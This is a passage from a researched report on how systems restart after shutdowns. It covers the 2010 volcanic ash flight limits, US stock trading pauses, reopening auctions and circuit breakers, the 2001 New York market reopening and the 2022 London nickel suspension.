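The new limit also required the Met Office to predict how much ash would be in the air, not just where it would be, as under zero tolerance. Its computer model of the cloud's dispersion needed an estimate of how much ash the volcano was emitting, and an error in that estimate carries through to the forecast. If forecasters had kept using the emission rate from before 18 April, they would have overstated the concentration of newly emitted ash by a factor of 10 to 100. Research aircraft and six ground-based laser instruments in the UK provided checks, but only at some places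 and times.

European authorities added a buffer of 60 nautical miles (111 km) around the no-fly zone to allow for uncertainty, and planned to keep it until evidence showed it was unnecessary. The CAA removed it in the UK on 10 May, after studying two more weeks of data. Such a buffer helps more with errors in the cloud's forecast position than with errors in the forecast amount of ash.

By 14 May, after more than three weeks of flying, the CAA had received no reports of engine or airframe damage. These flights provided far more experience than the test flights had, and they are good evidence that aircraft could fly safely through the conditions they met. They are weaker evidence that the limit itself was safe, because few flights are likely to have spent long in ash concentrations close to 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

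### Raising the limit under pressure

On 17 May ash grounded about 1,000 flights in northern Europe, and a no-fly zone covered Heathrow and Gatwick. From noon the next day, the CAA allowed flights for limited periods through ash concentrations of up to 4 milligrams per cubic metre. To use this "time-limited zone", an airline had to present a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. FlightGlobal reported that the case had to include the agreement of the aircraft and engine manufacturers. Flybe, a British regional airline, was the first to qualify.

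The CAA said it based the higher limit on a month of test-flight measurements, data from earlier ash incidents and further analysis by the manufacturers (Business Traveller, *CAA doubles the safe operating threshold of ash acceptable by engines*, 2010). But the permitted concentration had risen from zero to 4 milligrams in four weeks, and both increases came soon after heavy disruption. The COV6 summary attributes the relaxation partly to pressure from the airlines. The CAA's chief executive denied that airlines had pressured it into the April decision (*Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive Andrew Haines*), though he would have had reason to deny it even if it were true. During the closure, the international pilots' federation had insisted that safety rather than economics must drive any return to flying (eTurboNews).

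Cost pressure clearly affected when the limit was set. Scientists had asked for one for years without success, and the industry produced it within five days once it was losing hundreds of millions of euros a day. It is less clear that this pressure determined the limit's value. The engine makers withheld agreement through 18 and 19 April, when cancellations were at their worst, and the time-limited zone must have been in preparation before 17 May, since Flybe already had the manufacturers' agreement.

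Later work by Rolls-Royce gives some support to the May rule and exposes a weakness in the April one. Ash wears away the blades of the compressor at the front of the engine, then melts and sticks in the turbine behind it. Both effects make it more likely that the airflow will become unstable and the engine will lose thrust. The damage depends on the total amount of ash the engine takes in, so Clarkson uses a dose, which is concentration multiplied by time. Under guidance that Rolls-Royce issued in 2017, an engine needs inspection after a cumulative dose of 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre. An engine reaches this in one hour at 4 milligrams or two hours at 2 milligrams:

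0.004 g/m³ × 3,600 s = 0.002 g/m³ × 7,200 s = 14.4 g·s/m³.

The April rule would have allowed a three-hour flight through ash at 2 milligrams per cubic metre, a dose of 21.6 gram-seconds per cubic metre, but banned a half-hour flight at 4 milligrams, a dose of 7.2. The May rule limited time as well as concentration, but only in the denser zone. Rolls-Royce set the dose limit as a level below which safety margins should not fall significantly, so exceeding it does not mean that an engine will fail.

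### Was the closure excessive?

Airlines argued that the authorities had closed far more airspace than necessary. In *ATA remarks by Vice President, Operations and Safety Tom Hendricks*, Hendricks (2010), speaking for the main US airline association, said that the first warnings covered areas where the ash was as little as one ten-thousandth of the concentration thought to cause catastrophic engine failure. The second threshold, added by 20 April, was one-thousandth of that concentration. If these thresholds were the European scheme's 0.2 and 2 milligrams per cubic metre, both imply that catastrophic failure was thought to occur at about 2 grams per cubic metre. Airport Technology reported that a manager at NATS also said the new evidence showed the old criteria had been too cautious.

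The thousandfold margin is less reassuring because an engine's ash dose depends on exposure time as well as concentration. At 2 grams per cubic metre, an engine would reach Rolls-Royce's inspection dose in about seven seconds. At 2 milligrams per cubic metre, a thousandth of that concentration, it would take two hours, the length of an ordinary flight within Europe. Hendricks's figures are a good argument against banning flight in any trace of ash, but they do not show that 2 milligrams was the right limit.

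By contrast, Gislason and colleagues concluded from laboratory tests of the ash that concerns for air transport were "well grounded". They found that the particles were harder than an aircraft's windows, aluminium and paint, and stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. The glass in the ash began to soften at about 890°C and had melted completely by 1,147°C, while jet engines reach 1,500 to 2,000°C.

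The study shows that the ash could sandblast windows and melt inside engines, but not how much ash an engine can tolerate, because the team did not test engines or compare concentrations. They collected the explosive-phase sample on the ground, 55 kilometres from the crater, and the cloud had thinned considerably by the time it reached the rest of Europe.

The ash was dangerous in sufficient quantity, but much of the closed airspace probably held too little of it to endanger an aircraft. Closing the airspace was still reasonable, because on 15 April there was no agreed way to tell dangerous concentrations from safe ones. The more serious mistake was the industry's earlier failure to set a safe limit for ash, a hazard it already knew about.

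### From clean air to a competent airline

Under the old guidance, an airline could justify a flight only by showing that its route was free of ash. According to EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, ICAO members later agreed that an airline should be free to fly through forecast ash if it has shown in a safety risk assessment that it can do so safely. The airline still bears the burden of proof, but it must now prove its own competence rather than the absence of ash. ICAO's *Flight Safety and Volcanic Ash* (2021) says that an airline should satisfy its national authority that its information sources are accurate and that it can interpret them, including when they conflict.

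An airline can prepare its safety case before a volcano erupts, whereas US airports in 2001 had to certify themselves during the halt. The approach had an early test in May 2011, when another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, sent ash over Scotland. Airlines needed a safety case to fly in medium or high concentrations of ash, and the disruption lasted only a few days. The CAA credits better preparation, but the eruption also affected much less of UK airspace than the one in 2010, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

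The rule leaves the decision to fly with airlines, which lose money when their planes are grounded. Two safeguards limit the risk: the authority must accept the airline's assessment, and the airline pays for engine damage, which can require expensive repairs long before ash threatens a flight. Neither helps much if the forecast is badly wrong.

EASA's *Flight in Airspace with Contamination of Volcanic Ash* (2015) kept the boundaries of 0.2, 2 and 4 milligrams, but used them to label low, medium and high contamination on forecast charts. It recommended that states not normally close airspace because of forecast ash. They could do so near an erupting volcano or, as a last resort, when they could no longer rely on airlines' assessments to keep flights safe. Aircraft should still avoid ash that the crew can see or, at night and in cloud, detect by other means.

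EASA replaced this bulletin with a new one in December 2023. The new bulletin calls for an updated risk assessment that the national authority must approve, according to Transport Malta's *Guidelines on Volcanic Ash Cloud Operation* (2023). A circular from Spain's air traffic service, ENAIRE (2025), follows the new bulletin and makes each airline responsible for the safety of its flights in ash. The UK, now outside EASA, has a similar system. Its airlines need a CAA-accepted safety case before they fly in medium contamination, according to the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. EASA's bulletins are recommendations, so European states can still close their own airspace.

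## Reopening auctions after trading halts

If the price of a US stock moves too far within a few minutes, the exchange that lists it halts trading and reopens the stock through an auction, often only five minutes later. Stock exchanges agree on their limits in advance, and on most exchanges computers apply them, so nobody has to decide on the day whether a stock is ready to trade. In April 2010, by contrast, regulators and engine makers took five days to agree on a volcanic ash limit while aircraft stood idle.

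These rules grew out of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes, and some shares traded at one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a committee of exchanges advised by trading firms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the exchanges' joint plan, called Limit Up-Limit Down. The plan began as a trial in April 2013, and the SEC made it permanent with its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019).

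The plan has to deal with two kinds of price move. A typing error or a momentary shortage of buyers can send a price far from what the stock is worth, and price bands block such trades. But a stock can also lose a third of its value for good reason, and then the bands would stop buyers and sellers from trading at the new price. The pause and the auction let the price move to that level.

### From price band to trading pause

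A stock's reference price is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. A central data processor recalculates it continuously, but replaces the old figure only if the new one differs by at least 1 per cent and the old one has stood for at least 30 seconds. The processor sets price bands a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the bands are 5 per cent away, so a stock with a reference price of $100 has bands at $95 and $105. Exchanges must block trades outside the bands.

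Suppose that sellers push the $100 stock down until the lowest offer is $95. Under the *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (the LULD Plan), the stock enters a "limit state" and the bands stop moving. If buyers take or sellers withdraw all the shares offered at $95 within 15 seconds, trading continues with new bands. Otherwise, the primary listing exchange, usually the only one that lists the stock, declares a trading pause of at least five minutes, during which no exchange may trade the stock. The same process applies when buyers push the highest bid up to $105.

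Most limit states never become pauses, because buyers appear or sellers change their minds. The SEC noted in 2019 that more than 90 per cent end in less than five seconds.

### How an auction finds one price

During the pause, the exchange collects orders without executing them. These include market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, and limit orders, which set the worst price the sender will accept. For each possible price, the exchange counts how many shares buyers would buy and how many sellers would sell, and it chooses the price at which the most shares can trade. Everyone who trades in the auction gets that price, and continuous trading then resumes.

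Suppose after five minutes the exchange has market orders to sell 4,000 shares of the paused stock and a limit order to sell another 1,000 at $91 or more. Buyers have placed limit orders for 1,000 shares at up to $93, 1,000 at up to $91, 1,500 at up to $89 and 2,000 at up to $88.

| Price | Buyers would take | Sellers would supply | Shares traded | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $93 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 to sell |
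| $91 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 to sell |
| $89 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 500 to sell |
| $88 | 5,500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 to buy |

The most shares trade at $88. The imbalance is the number of shares left over on one side at a given price. Unmatched market orders cause more trouble than other leftover orders because their senders will accept any price, so they can move the price a long way once continuous trading begins. At $88 there is a buyer for every market order, and the only orders left over are from buyers who did not want to pay more than $88.

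The exchange publishes the likely auction price and the order imbalance during the pause. An investor who thinks the stock is worth $92 can see that it is about to sell for $88 and send in a buy order, which raises the auction price. The auction therefore works well only if investors are watching and have some idea of what the stock is worth.

### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted and reopened hundreds of securities within about an hour, often several times each. Share prices were falling around the world because of fears about China's economy. The SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, had fallen more than 5 per cent before the market opened at 9:30. The fund was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 but had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, according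 to the staff's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

Most of the halts affected exchange-traded products, chiefly funds whose shares trade like a stock but represent a basket of other stocks. Market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell, normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but that morning they often could not see that value. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens its stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price fell by more than 90 per cent for exchange-traded products, while people were trying to sell far more than usual.

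SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that follows Nasdaq stocks was also extremely volatile even though all of those stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the halts in funds to a surge in trading volume as people willing to take the other side withdrew.

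The reopenings went badly. A fund of low-volatility stocks, for example, reopened at 9:36:00, 9:42:00 and 9:48:00, and was halted again exactly 15 seconds later each time. Since a limit state lasts 15 seconds before a pause, the price must have reached its band almost immediately after each auction, which means the auctions had set prices at which nobody was willing to keep trading.

One cause was a limit on auction prices. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists exchange-traded products, kept each reopening price within a "collar", a permitted range around the last price. If the orders balanced only at a price outside the collar, the exchange held the auction at a price inside it and left some orders unexecuted. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that SEC staff identified this problem. In the order book above, an auction at $90 would match only 2,000 of the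 4,000 shares that holders want to sell at any price. The other 2,000 would push the price down again as soon as trading resumed. NYSE Arca later admitted in a 2015 Federal Register notice that its collars had been too narrow.

A second weakness was that other exchanges could start trading a stock without an auction if the primary exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes. Their bands then started from the last reference price before the pause, $100 in the example, although the stock had already fallen to $95. Some trades after reopening auctions could also briefly take place outside any bands, according to NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview*. The ICI, which represents US investment funds, argued that the halts had worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated their reopening rules.

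According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, head of the brokerage firm Convergex, told the committee that market makers often did not take part in the reopening auctions and that this kept the cycle of halts going. Traders also complained that five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

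About 60 per cent of the halts interrupted rising prices. *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper by the fund manager BlackRock (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), counted 773 halts at the upper band and 505 at the lower one. Many funds had probably fallen well below the value of their holdings, and the halts slowed their recovery.

### The Twelfth Amendment

The exchanges fixed the reopening procedure in an amendment that the SEC approved in January 2017 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market*, Federal Register) and that took effect that November. A pause now lasts until the primary exchange has reopened the stock, however long that takes, and nobody may trade it until new price bands are in place. This collects all the orders in one auction instead of spreading them across exchanges.

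Before the amendment, if the primary exchange failed to reopen a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading it. Now the halt continues on all exchanges. To prevent a computer failure at one exchange from keeping a stock shut indefinitely, the amendment lets other exchanges resume trading after ten minutes if the primary exchange reports that a technical fault prevents it from reopening. Their price bands then start from the price at which the stock stopped trading, and are three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds. The exception for technical faults doesn't apply when the primary exchange can't find a suitable price.

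The primary exchanges also agreed on a common test for reopening. NYSE Arca set it out in October 2016 in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*. An automated auction may go ahead only if it would fill every market order and produce a price inside the collar. Otherwise, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar. On the NYSE itself, a designated market maker, a firm responsible for trading in a particular stock, reopens the stock instead.

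For the $100 stock that stopped at $95, each extension widens the collar by the same $4.75, which is 5 per cent of $95. Because the pressure came from sellers, only the bottom of the collar moves, and the top stays at the old upper band of $105.

| Test | Minutes after the pause began | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auction | 5 | $95 − $4.75 = $90.25 | $105 |
| First extension | 10 | $90.25 − $4.75 = $85.50 | $105 |
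| Second extension | Any time from 10 to 15 | $85.50 − $4.75 = $80.75 | $105 |

With the order book above, the auction fails at five minutes. Its price of $88 is below the collar's lower limit of $90.25, and inside the collar the exchange could fill only half of the market orders. Suppose one more buyer offers during the extension to take 1,000 shares at up to $89. Buyers would now take 4,500 shares at $89, sellers would supply 4,000, and every market order would be filled. The auction passes at the ten-minute mark because $89 is above the wider collar's lower limit of $85.50. The stock reopens at $89, with new bands at $84.55 and $93.45. Without the new buyer, it would have reopened at $88, which is also inside the wider collar.

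If the orders had balanced at $83, the auction would also have failed at ten minutes. The next collar would have reached down to $80.75, and the stock could have reopened as soon as the exchange widened the collar, because from the second extension onwards the exchange does not have to wait the full five minutes. If buyers had begun to outnumber sellers during the pause, the exchange would have widened the top of the collar and left the bottom where it was.

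Because the collar keeps widening, the restart condition gets easier to satisfy even if the orders do not change. If the collar stayed fixed, a company that had really lost half its value might never reopen, since its shares could not trade at $90.25 or more. Under the formula, a stock whose orders balance at $50 needs nine extensions and can reopen 45 minutes after the pause began. The exchange requires a longer wait for a larger move, without judging whether $50 is the right price. The reasoning is that a price displayed publicly for 45 minutes, with nobody willing to pay more, is probably not a mistake.

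This reasoning depends on potential buyers paying attention. If market makers stayed out of the auctions again, the collar would keep widening and the stock would eventually reopen at a poor price. Anyone who sold at that price would have little recourse, because members of the exchange cannot ask it to cancel trades in a reopening auction as clearly erroneous. NYSE Arca added several features to draw in buyers. It publishes whether the auction would succeed if held at that moment, and it accepts a type of order that trades only if doing so reduces an imbalance. In the last five seconds before the auction, it also rejects or sets aside orders that could make the imbalance worse.

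If a stock is still paused ten minutes before the end of the trading day, the exchange puts it into the 4:00 p.m. closing auction instead of holding a reopening auction. The closing auction uses the widest price collar that the stock had reached.

Another amendment had already cut unnecessary halts by about 75 per cent, according to NYSE. Before the change, when a stock opened without a trade, the plan set its reference price at the midpoint between the buying and selling quotes, which could be far from a realistic price. From July 2016 it used the previous day's closing price instead.

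The exchanges reported that prices after reopenings had been stable since the Twelfth Amendment, including in the volatile market of February 2018, but according to the SEC they conceded that nothing like 24 August 2015 had happened again. March 2020 was a harder test, because only some exchanges then used widening collars after a market-wide halt. The MWCB Working Group found that exchange-traded products on NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX, which used the collars, were less likely to be paused again within five or 30 minutes than products on Nasdaq, which did not. The exchanges list different funds, so the collars may not explain all of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted widening collars for reopenings after market-wide halts.

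### Halting the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker halts all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500 falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can occur only once a day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The only condition for restarting after a 15-minute halt is that the time has passed, and each stock then reopens through its own auction.

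The exchanges created circuit breakers after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 per cent, and have changed the thresholds repeatedly since. The table uses figures from the MWCB Working Group.

| Rules from | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points in the Dow (12% or 19%) | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points in the Dow (5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
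| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |

The halts became shorter partly because exchanges and brokers could process large numbers of orders faster. The thresholds fell after 2010 because the flash crash had not been deep enough to trigger the 10 per cent rule.

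A circuit breaker can also fail to trigger because the index it relies on uses old prices. On 24 August 2015 the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2 per cent, while the stocks in it were down about 8 per cent at their latest prices. The index provider was still using the previous Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that had not opened on the NYSE, so the index did not reach the 7 per cent fall that triggers a halt. The provider later started using prices from all exchanges.

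In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the market reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Fall at the day's lowest point | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Reopening was fastest on 18 March. All the stocks had been trading for hours before that halt, so investors had recent prices to go by, and traders had been through three halts in the previous nine days. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before the opening auctions for most S&P 500 stocks had taken place. That day had the most Limit Up-Limit Down pauses after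 the reopening, especially in the first half hour. Most pauses across the four days occurred at the upper band, as prices recovered from the initial fall.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It found that quoted prices became steadier after the reopenings, and that the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions in January. These findings are good evidence that the halts did not drive buyers away, but weaker evidence that they calmed the market. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes of the day are normally the most volatile, so trading would probably have become steadier by 9:50 without a halt. The conclusions may also be biased, because the exchanges were judging their own rules.

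In 2020 a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms recommended that S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index, reopen before stocks after a halt. The two used to reopen together. Since October 2020 the futures have reopened after ten minutes, five minutes before stocks can, so investors can see a price for the whole market before they decide what to bid for individual shares. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges also discovered that they had different plans for opening on the morning after a 20 per cent fall. In March 2020 they agreed to open as they would on any other day.

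### Do halts calm trading or pull prices to the limit?

A halt could calm a market by giving people time to check the news, correct mistakes and find buyers. But the prospect of a halt could make a fall worse, through what economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to halt after a 7 per cent fall may sell at 6 per cent to avoid being unable to sell later, and if enough people do so, their selling causes the halt.

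SEC economists found that Limit Up-Limit Down reduced brief extreme price moves compared with the single-stock halts it replaced, although the SEC acknowledged that the result depended on the method. The exchanges also had to cancel fewer trades. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in less heavily traded stocks, but it used data from before the 2016 correction to reference prices, which may explain the result. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that the March 2020 halts had also worked.

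The first use of the US circuit breakers, on 27 October 1997, is the best American evidence for a magnet effect. The Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., a fall of only 4.5 per cent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading reopened, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a view that selling may have increased because the two thresholds were close together and traders knew the second would end the day's trading. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited similar evidence from China, where selling intensified as the market approached a 7 per cent limit, and recommended raising the US threshold to 10 per cent.

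The working group rejected that recommendation after March 2020, arguing that the index had continued to fall after each reopening and had settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent. But a magnet effect would appear as faster selling before a halt, which prices after the halt cannot show. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold in a second, leaving traders no time to react to it. It approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The group's better evidence comes from a single day, 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back without reaching 7 per cent.

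A short halt gives people little reason to rush to sell. Someone who fails to sell before a five-minute or 15-minute halt can usually sell soon afterwards, while someone caught by a closure for the day has to hold the shares overnight. The 1997 case involved a closure for the day. It is therefore reasonable to think that the short US halts do little to pull prices towards their thresholds, but that the 20 per cent threshold, which closes the market for the day, might. The market has never reached that threshold, and the working group drew no conclusion about it.

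The position of the limits can cause unnecessary halts even when nobody is anticipating a halt. Until February 2020, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and many stocks entered a pause when the bands narrowed at 9:45, although their prices had not moved much. The exchanges removed the wider morning bands. Their analysis of past data suggested that this could quadruple limit states and pauses in ordinary stocks early in the day, but they expected traders to adjust their quotes. The SEC accepted the change because it would prevent trades at mistaken prices, and asked the exchanges to report whether traders had adjusted.

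According to SIFMA, Noll told the SEC committee that most fund managers want markets to stay open even when prices are "flawed". This approach suits investors who can wait for a better price better than those whose market orders execute at the bottom of a brief collapse.

### Trading through the night

The Limit Up-Limit Down plan applies only during regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but exchanges are preparing to trade for most of the day and night. PolicyRisk's *New Exchange Joins Volatility Squad* (2025) reports that 24X National Exchange, founded for that purpose, joined the plan on 12 August 2025. In July 2025 the exchange MEMX recommended extending price bands to new trading hours that would begin at about 9:00 p.m. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025) reports that in its poll of members, 74 per cent wanted protections during all open hours.

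Price bands are easier to extend to overnight trading than reopening auctions are. An auction needs traders willing to judge the price, and a five-minute extension at 3 a.m. may attract none. The collar would then widen without anyone having examined the price, which removes the main justification for widening it. MEMX doubted whether halts are necessary or helpful overnight if trading stays within bands around a fixed reference price. With such bands, however, a stock's price could not move beyond its band, even after important news.

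In 2026 the exchanges proposed phasing in further price protections, according to an SEC release. The first phase would restrain sharp short-term price moves in individual securities, using limits based on those of certain alternative trading systems, which are private trading venues outside the exchanges.

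## Markets reopened after days of closure: New York 2001 and London nickel 2022

US stock exchanges stayed shut for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, their longest closure since the 1930s. An auction can reopen a stock only if brokers can send orders to it, and after the attacks many of the largest brokers in New York could not. The exchanges reopened on Monday 17 September. No rule set the date, so the exchanges and the main trading firms chose it in meetings.

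In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME), where producers and investors trade contracts for industrial metals, suspended nickel trading for eight days after the price rose uncontrollably. On the day of the halt, it published conditions for reopening.

### New York: who could connect

The exchanges themselves decided not to open on 11 September, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Harvey L. Pitt* (2001). GAO's *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003) reports that damage put only the American Stock Exchange out of action. The obstacle to reopening was the loss of telephone lines and offices at the firms that trade on the exchanges.

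That afternoon a 46-storey building next to the twin towers collapsed into a switching centre owned by Verizon, the main local telephone company. Debris cut the cables and water flooded the vaults that held them. CNN (2001) reported that Verizon had to restore about 4.4 million data circuits and that a fifth of the stock exchange's data normally passed through the centre. Seven of the ten largest broker-dealers, firms that trade for customers and for themselves, had substantial operations in the World Trade Center or across the street. One took over a hotel in midtown Manhattan and turned the bedrooms into offices. Another moved to New Jersey and tried to rebuild hundreds of direct lines to its customers.

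Many firms also found that their backup arrangements did not work. Some had paid two telephone companies for separate lines, but both lines ran through the same Verizon building. Others moved to backup offices that were connected to the main sites of the organisations they dealt with, but not to those organisations' backup sites. A firm won't find these missing connections if it tests its backup office while everyone else is working normally.

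By Friday 14 September, the firms able to trade accounted for about 60 per cent of normal orders. The exchanges could have opened with those firms, but GAO gives several reasons why they waited. There might have been too few buyers and sellers for orderly trading. A partial opening would also have been unfair to small investors, who usually have only one broker, while large institutions use several. Repaired lines kept failing without warning, and exchange officials and regulators feared that opening and then closing again would badly damage investors' confidence. Pitt also did not want to send 10,000 to 15,000 workers into lower Manhattan while rescuers were still looking for survivors.

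Pitt (2001) told Congress in *The State of the Nation's Financial Markets* that the exchanges and the main firms decided when to reopen in consultation with the SEC. At meetings on 12 and 13 September they agreed unanimously to reopen bond and futures markets on the 13th and stock and options markets on the 17th. They considered the rescue work, the safety of returning staff, electricity and telecommunications, but GAO and Pitt mention no minimum share of firms that had to be connected. These firms were reasonable judges of the timing because they would lose business from a long closure and also suffer from a failed reopening. Small investors had no representatives of their own at the meetings and depended on the SEC.

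Pitt reported no major problems in the bond market after it reopened, but GAO describes serious trouble in completing trades. On 12 September, trades in government securities worth more than $450 billion failed because the money or the securities did not reach the other party, compared with about $500 million on a normal day. Failures averaged about $100 billion a day until 28 September. Many of the failed trades dated from before the attacks, so the reopening did not cause all the failures. Still, the market resumed while one of its two main clearing banks could not exchange payment instructions with the clearing corporation. The Federal Reserve provided about $323 billion in emergency funding over four days, which helped prevent the failures from bankrupting firms.

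### The weekend test

Moving the stock market's reopening from Friday to Monday kept it closed for one more trading day but gave engineers three more days to work. Verizon had about 2,000 workers in the area, according to eWeek's *Carriers Race to Reconnect Stock Exchange*, and planned to test the circuits to the exchange and the brokers over the weekend.

The exchanges, trading firms and clearing organizations (which make sure that buyers get their securities and sellers their money) then tested their systems and connections together, so they could find faults in the links between firms, including those between two relocated offices. Pitt said the tests found only minor problems, which the participants quickly fixed.

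The SEC also relaxed some of its rules, using emergency powers for the first time. Companies could buy back their own shares without the usual limits on volume and timing, and brokers could ignore the closed days when calculating the capital they had to hold. The SEC rejected other requests, including one for a ban on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. On 21 September the SEC extended the relief for five business days, to the 28th (SEC, 2001).

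Pitt described the buybacks as a way to increase liquidity, the ease with which investors can find someone to trade with. The buybacks also brought extra buyers into a market that many people expected to fall. The SEC was therefore not entirely neutral about prices, although Pitt told Congress that it did "not preside over the direction of the markets".

Trading resumed at 9:30 a.m. on 17 September. Share prices fell heavily, but the exchanges handled record volumes without significant operational problems. This is good evidence that the repairs and tests had worked, since heavy traffic would have exposed weak connections. It is weaker evidence of how well the exchanges would have coped with damage to their own buildings. The New York Stock Exchange had no backup trading floor, and GAO concluded that the closure would probably have lasted longer if a major exchange or clearing organization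 had been hit.

GAO found in 2003 that regulators were setting recovery goals for clearing but not for trading. The SEC had asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to be able to trade each other's stocks in an emergency, but the exchanges had not fully tested the arrangement. GAO recommended that the SEC set goals for resuming trading, identify the organizations that had to be ready, and test the plans.

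### London's conditions for reopening

The nickel crisis was a short squeeze. Traders with short positions had sold nickel for future delivery and would lose money if the price rose. As it rose, they had to deposit more cash, called margin, to cover their losses. Some bought nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price up further.

The price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) was just under $30,000 a tonne when trading opened on Monday 7 March 2022, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets. It reached $101,365 soon after 6 a.m. on Tuesday, then fell back to about $80,000. At that price, LME members would have owed about $20 billion in margin, and several would probably have defaulted. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and later cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion.

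That day, LME's *Nickel Suspension Update* (2022) set out two criteria for reopening:

- operational procedures for a safe reopening, including a daily limit on price moves;
- an analysis of whether holders of large long and short positions could cancel them against each other before trading resumed.

The exchange did not expect to reopen before 11 March, and it promised to announce the date by 2 p.m. on the business day before reopening. The second criterion addressed the danger that short holders would all rush to buy when trading resumed. The LME asked holders of more than 100 lots, the standard units of trading, whether they would volunteer to close positions at about 10 per cent above the closing price on 7 March.

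Both criteria were tasks for LME to complete rather than market conditions that had to be met before reopening. On 14 March, LME's *Nickel Market Update* (2022) reported that too few holders were likely to take part in the cancellation scheme. LME dropped the scheme and then declared both criteria met. The second criterion required only an analysis, so LME could meet it without removing any short positions.

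Tsingshan, a Chinese metals group with a large short position, had agreed a standstill with its banks, as reported in *LME imposes price limits for the first time after nickel crisis*. This mattered more than the changes LME had listed as conditions for restarting trading. The banks would neither demand more margin nor close Tsingshan's nickel positions, so the company was less likely to have to buy nickel whatever the price. LME cited the banks' support as a sign that the risk of further disorder might have fallen, but had not made it a restart condition.

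The LME also wrote the criteria without knowing everything that had gone wrong. It planned to enforce the daily limits with its price bands. The FCA found that staff in Hong Kong had switched off the nickel price bands at about 4:49 that morning, leaving them off during the worst of the price rise, and that senior managers did not learn of this until about 9 March.

Some of the measures announced on 14 March addressed the causes of the squeeze. Many of the large positions were in private contracts outside the exchange, which LME could not see, so members now had to report such positions above 100 lots every business day. LME also halved the position size at which it would ask a holder for an explanation, from 6,000 lots to 3,000. It postponed deliveries due in the first week to 23 March.

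### The first session

The LME had first suggested a daily price limit of 10 per cent, but it reopened nickel trading with a limit of 5 per cent. The limit was meant to keep losses and margin payments manageable. Nickel had closed at about $48,000 a tonne on 7 March, so the price could move by no more than $2,400 a tonne on the first day, and a trader with a position of 10,000 tonnes could lose at most $24 million. Trading could continue at the limit, but the system was supposed to reject orders beyond it.

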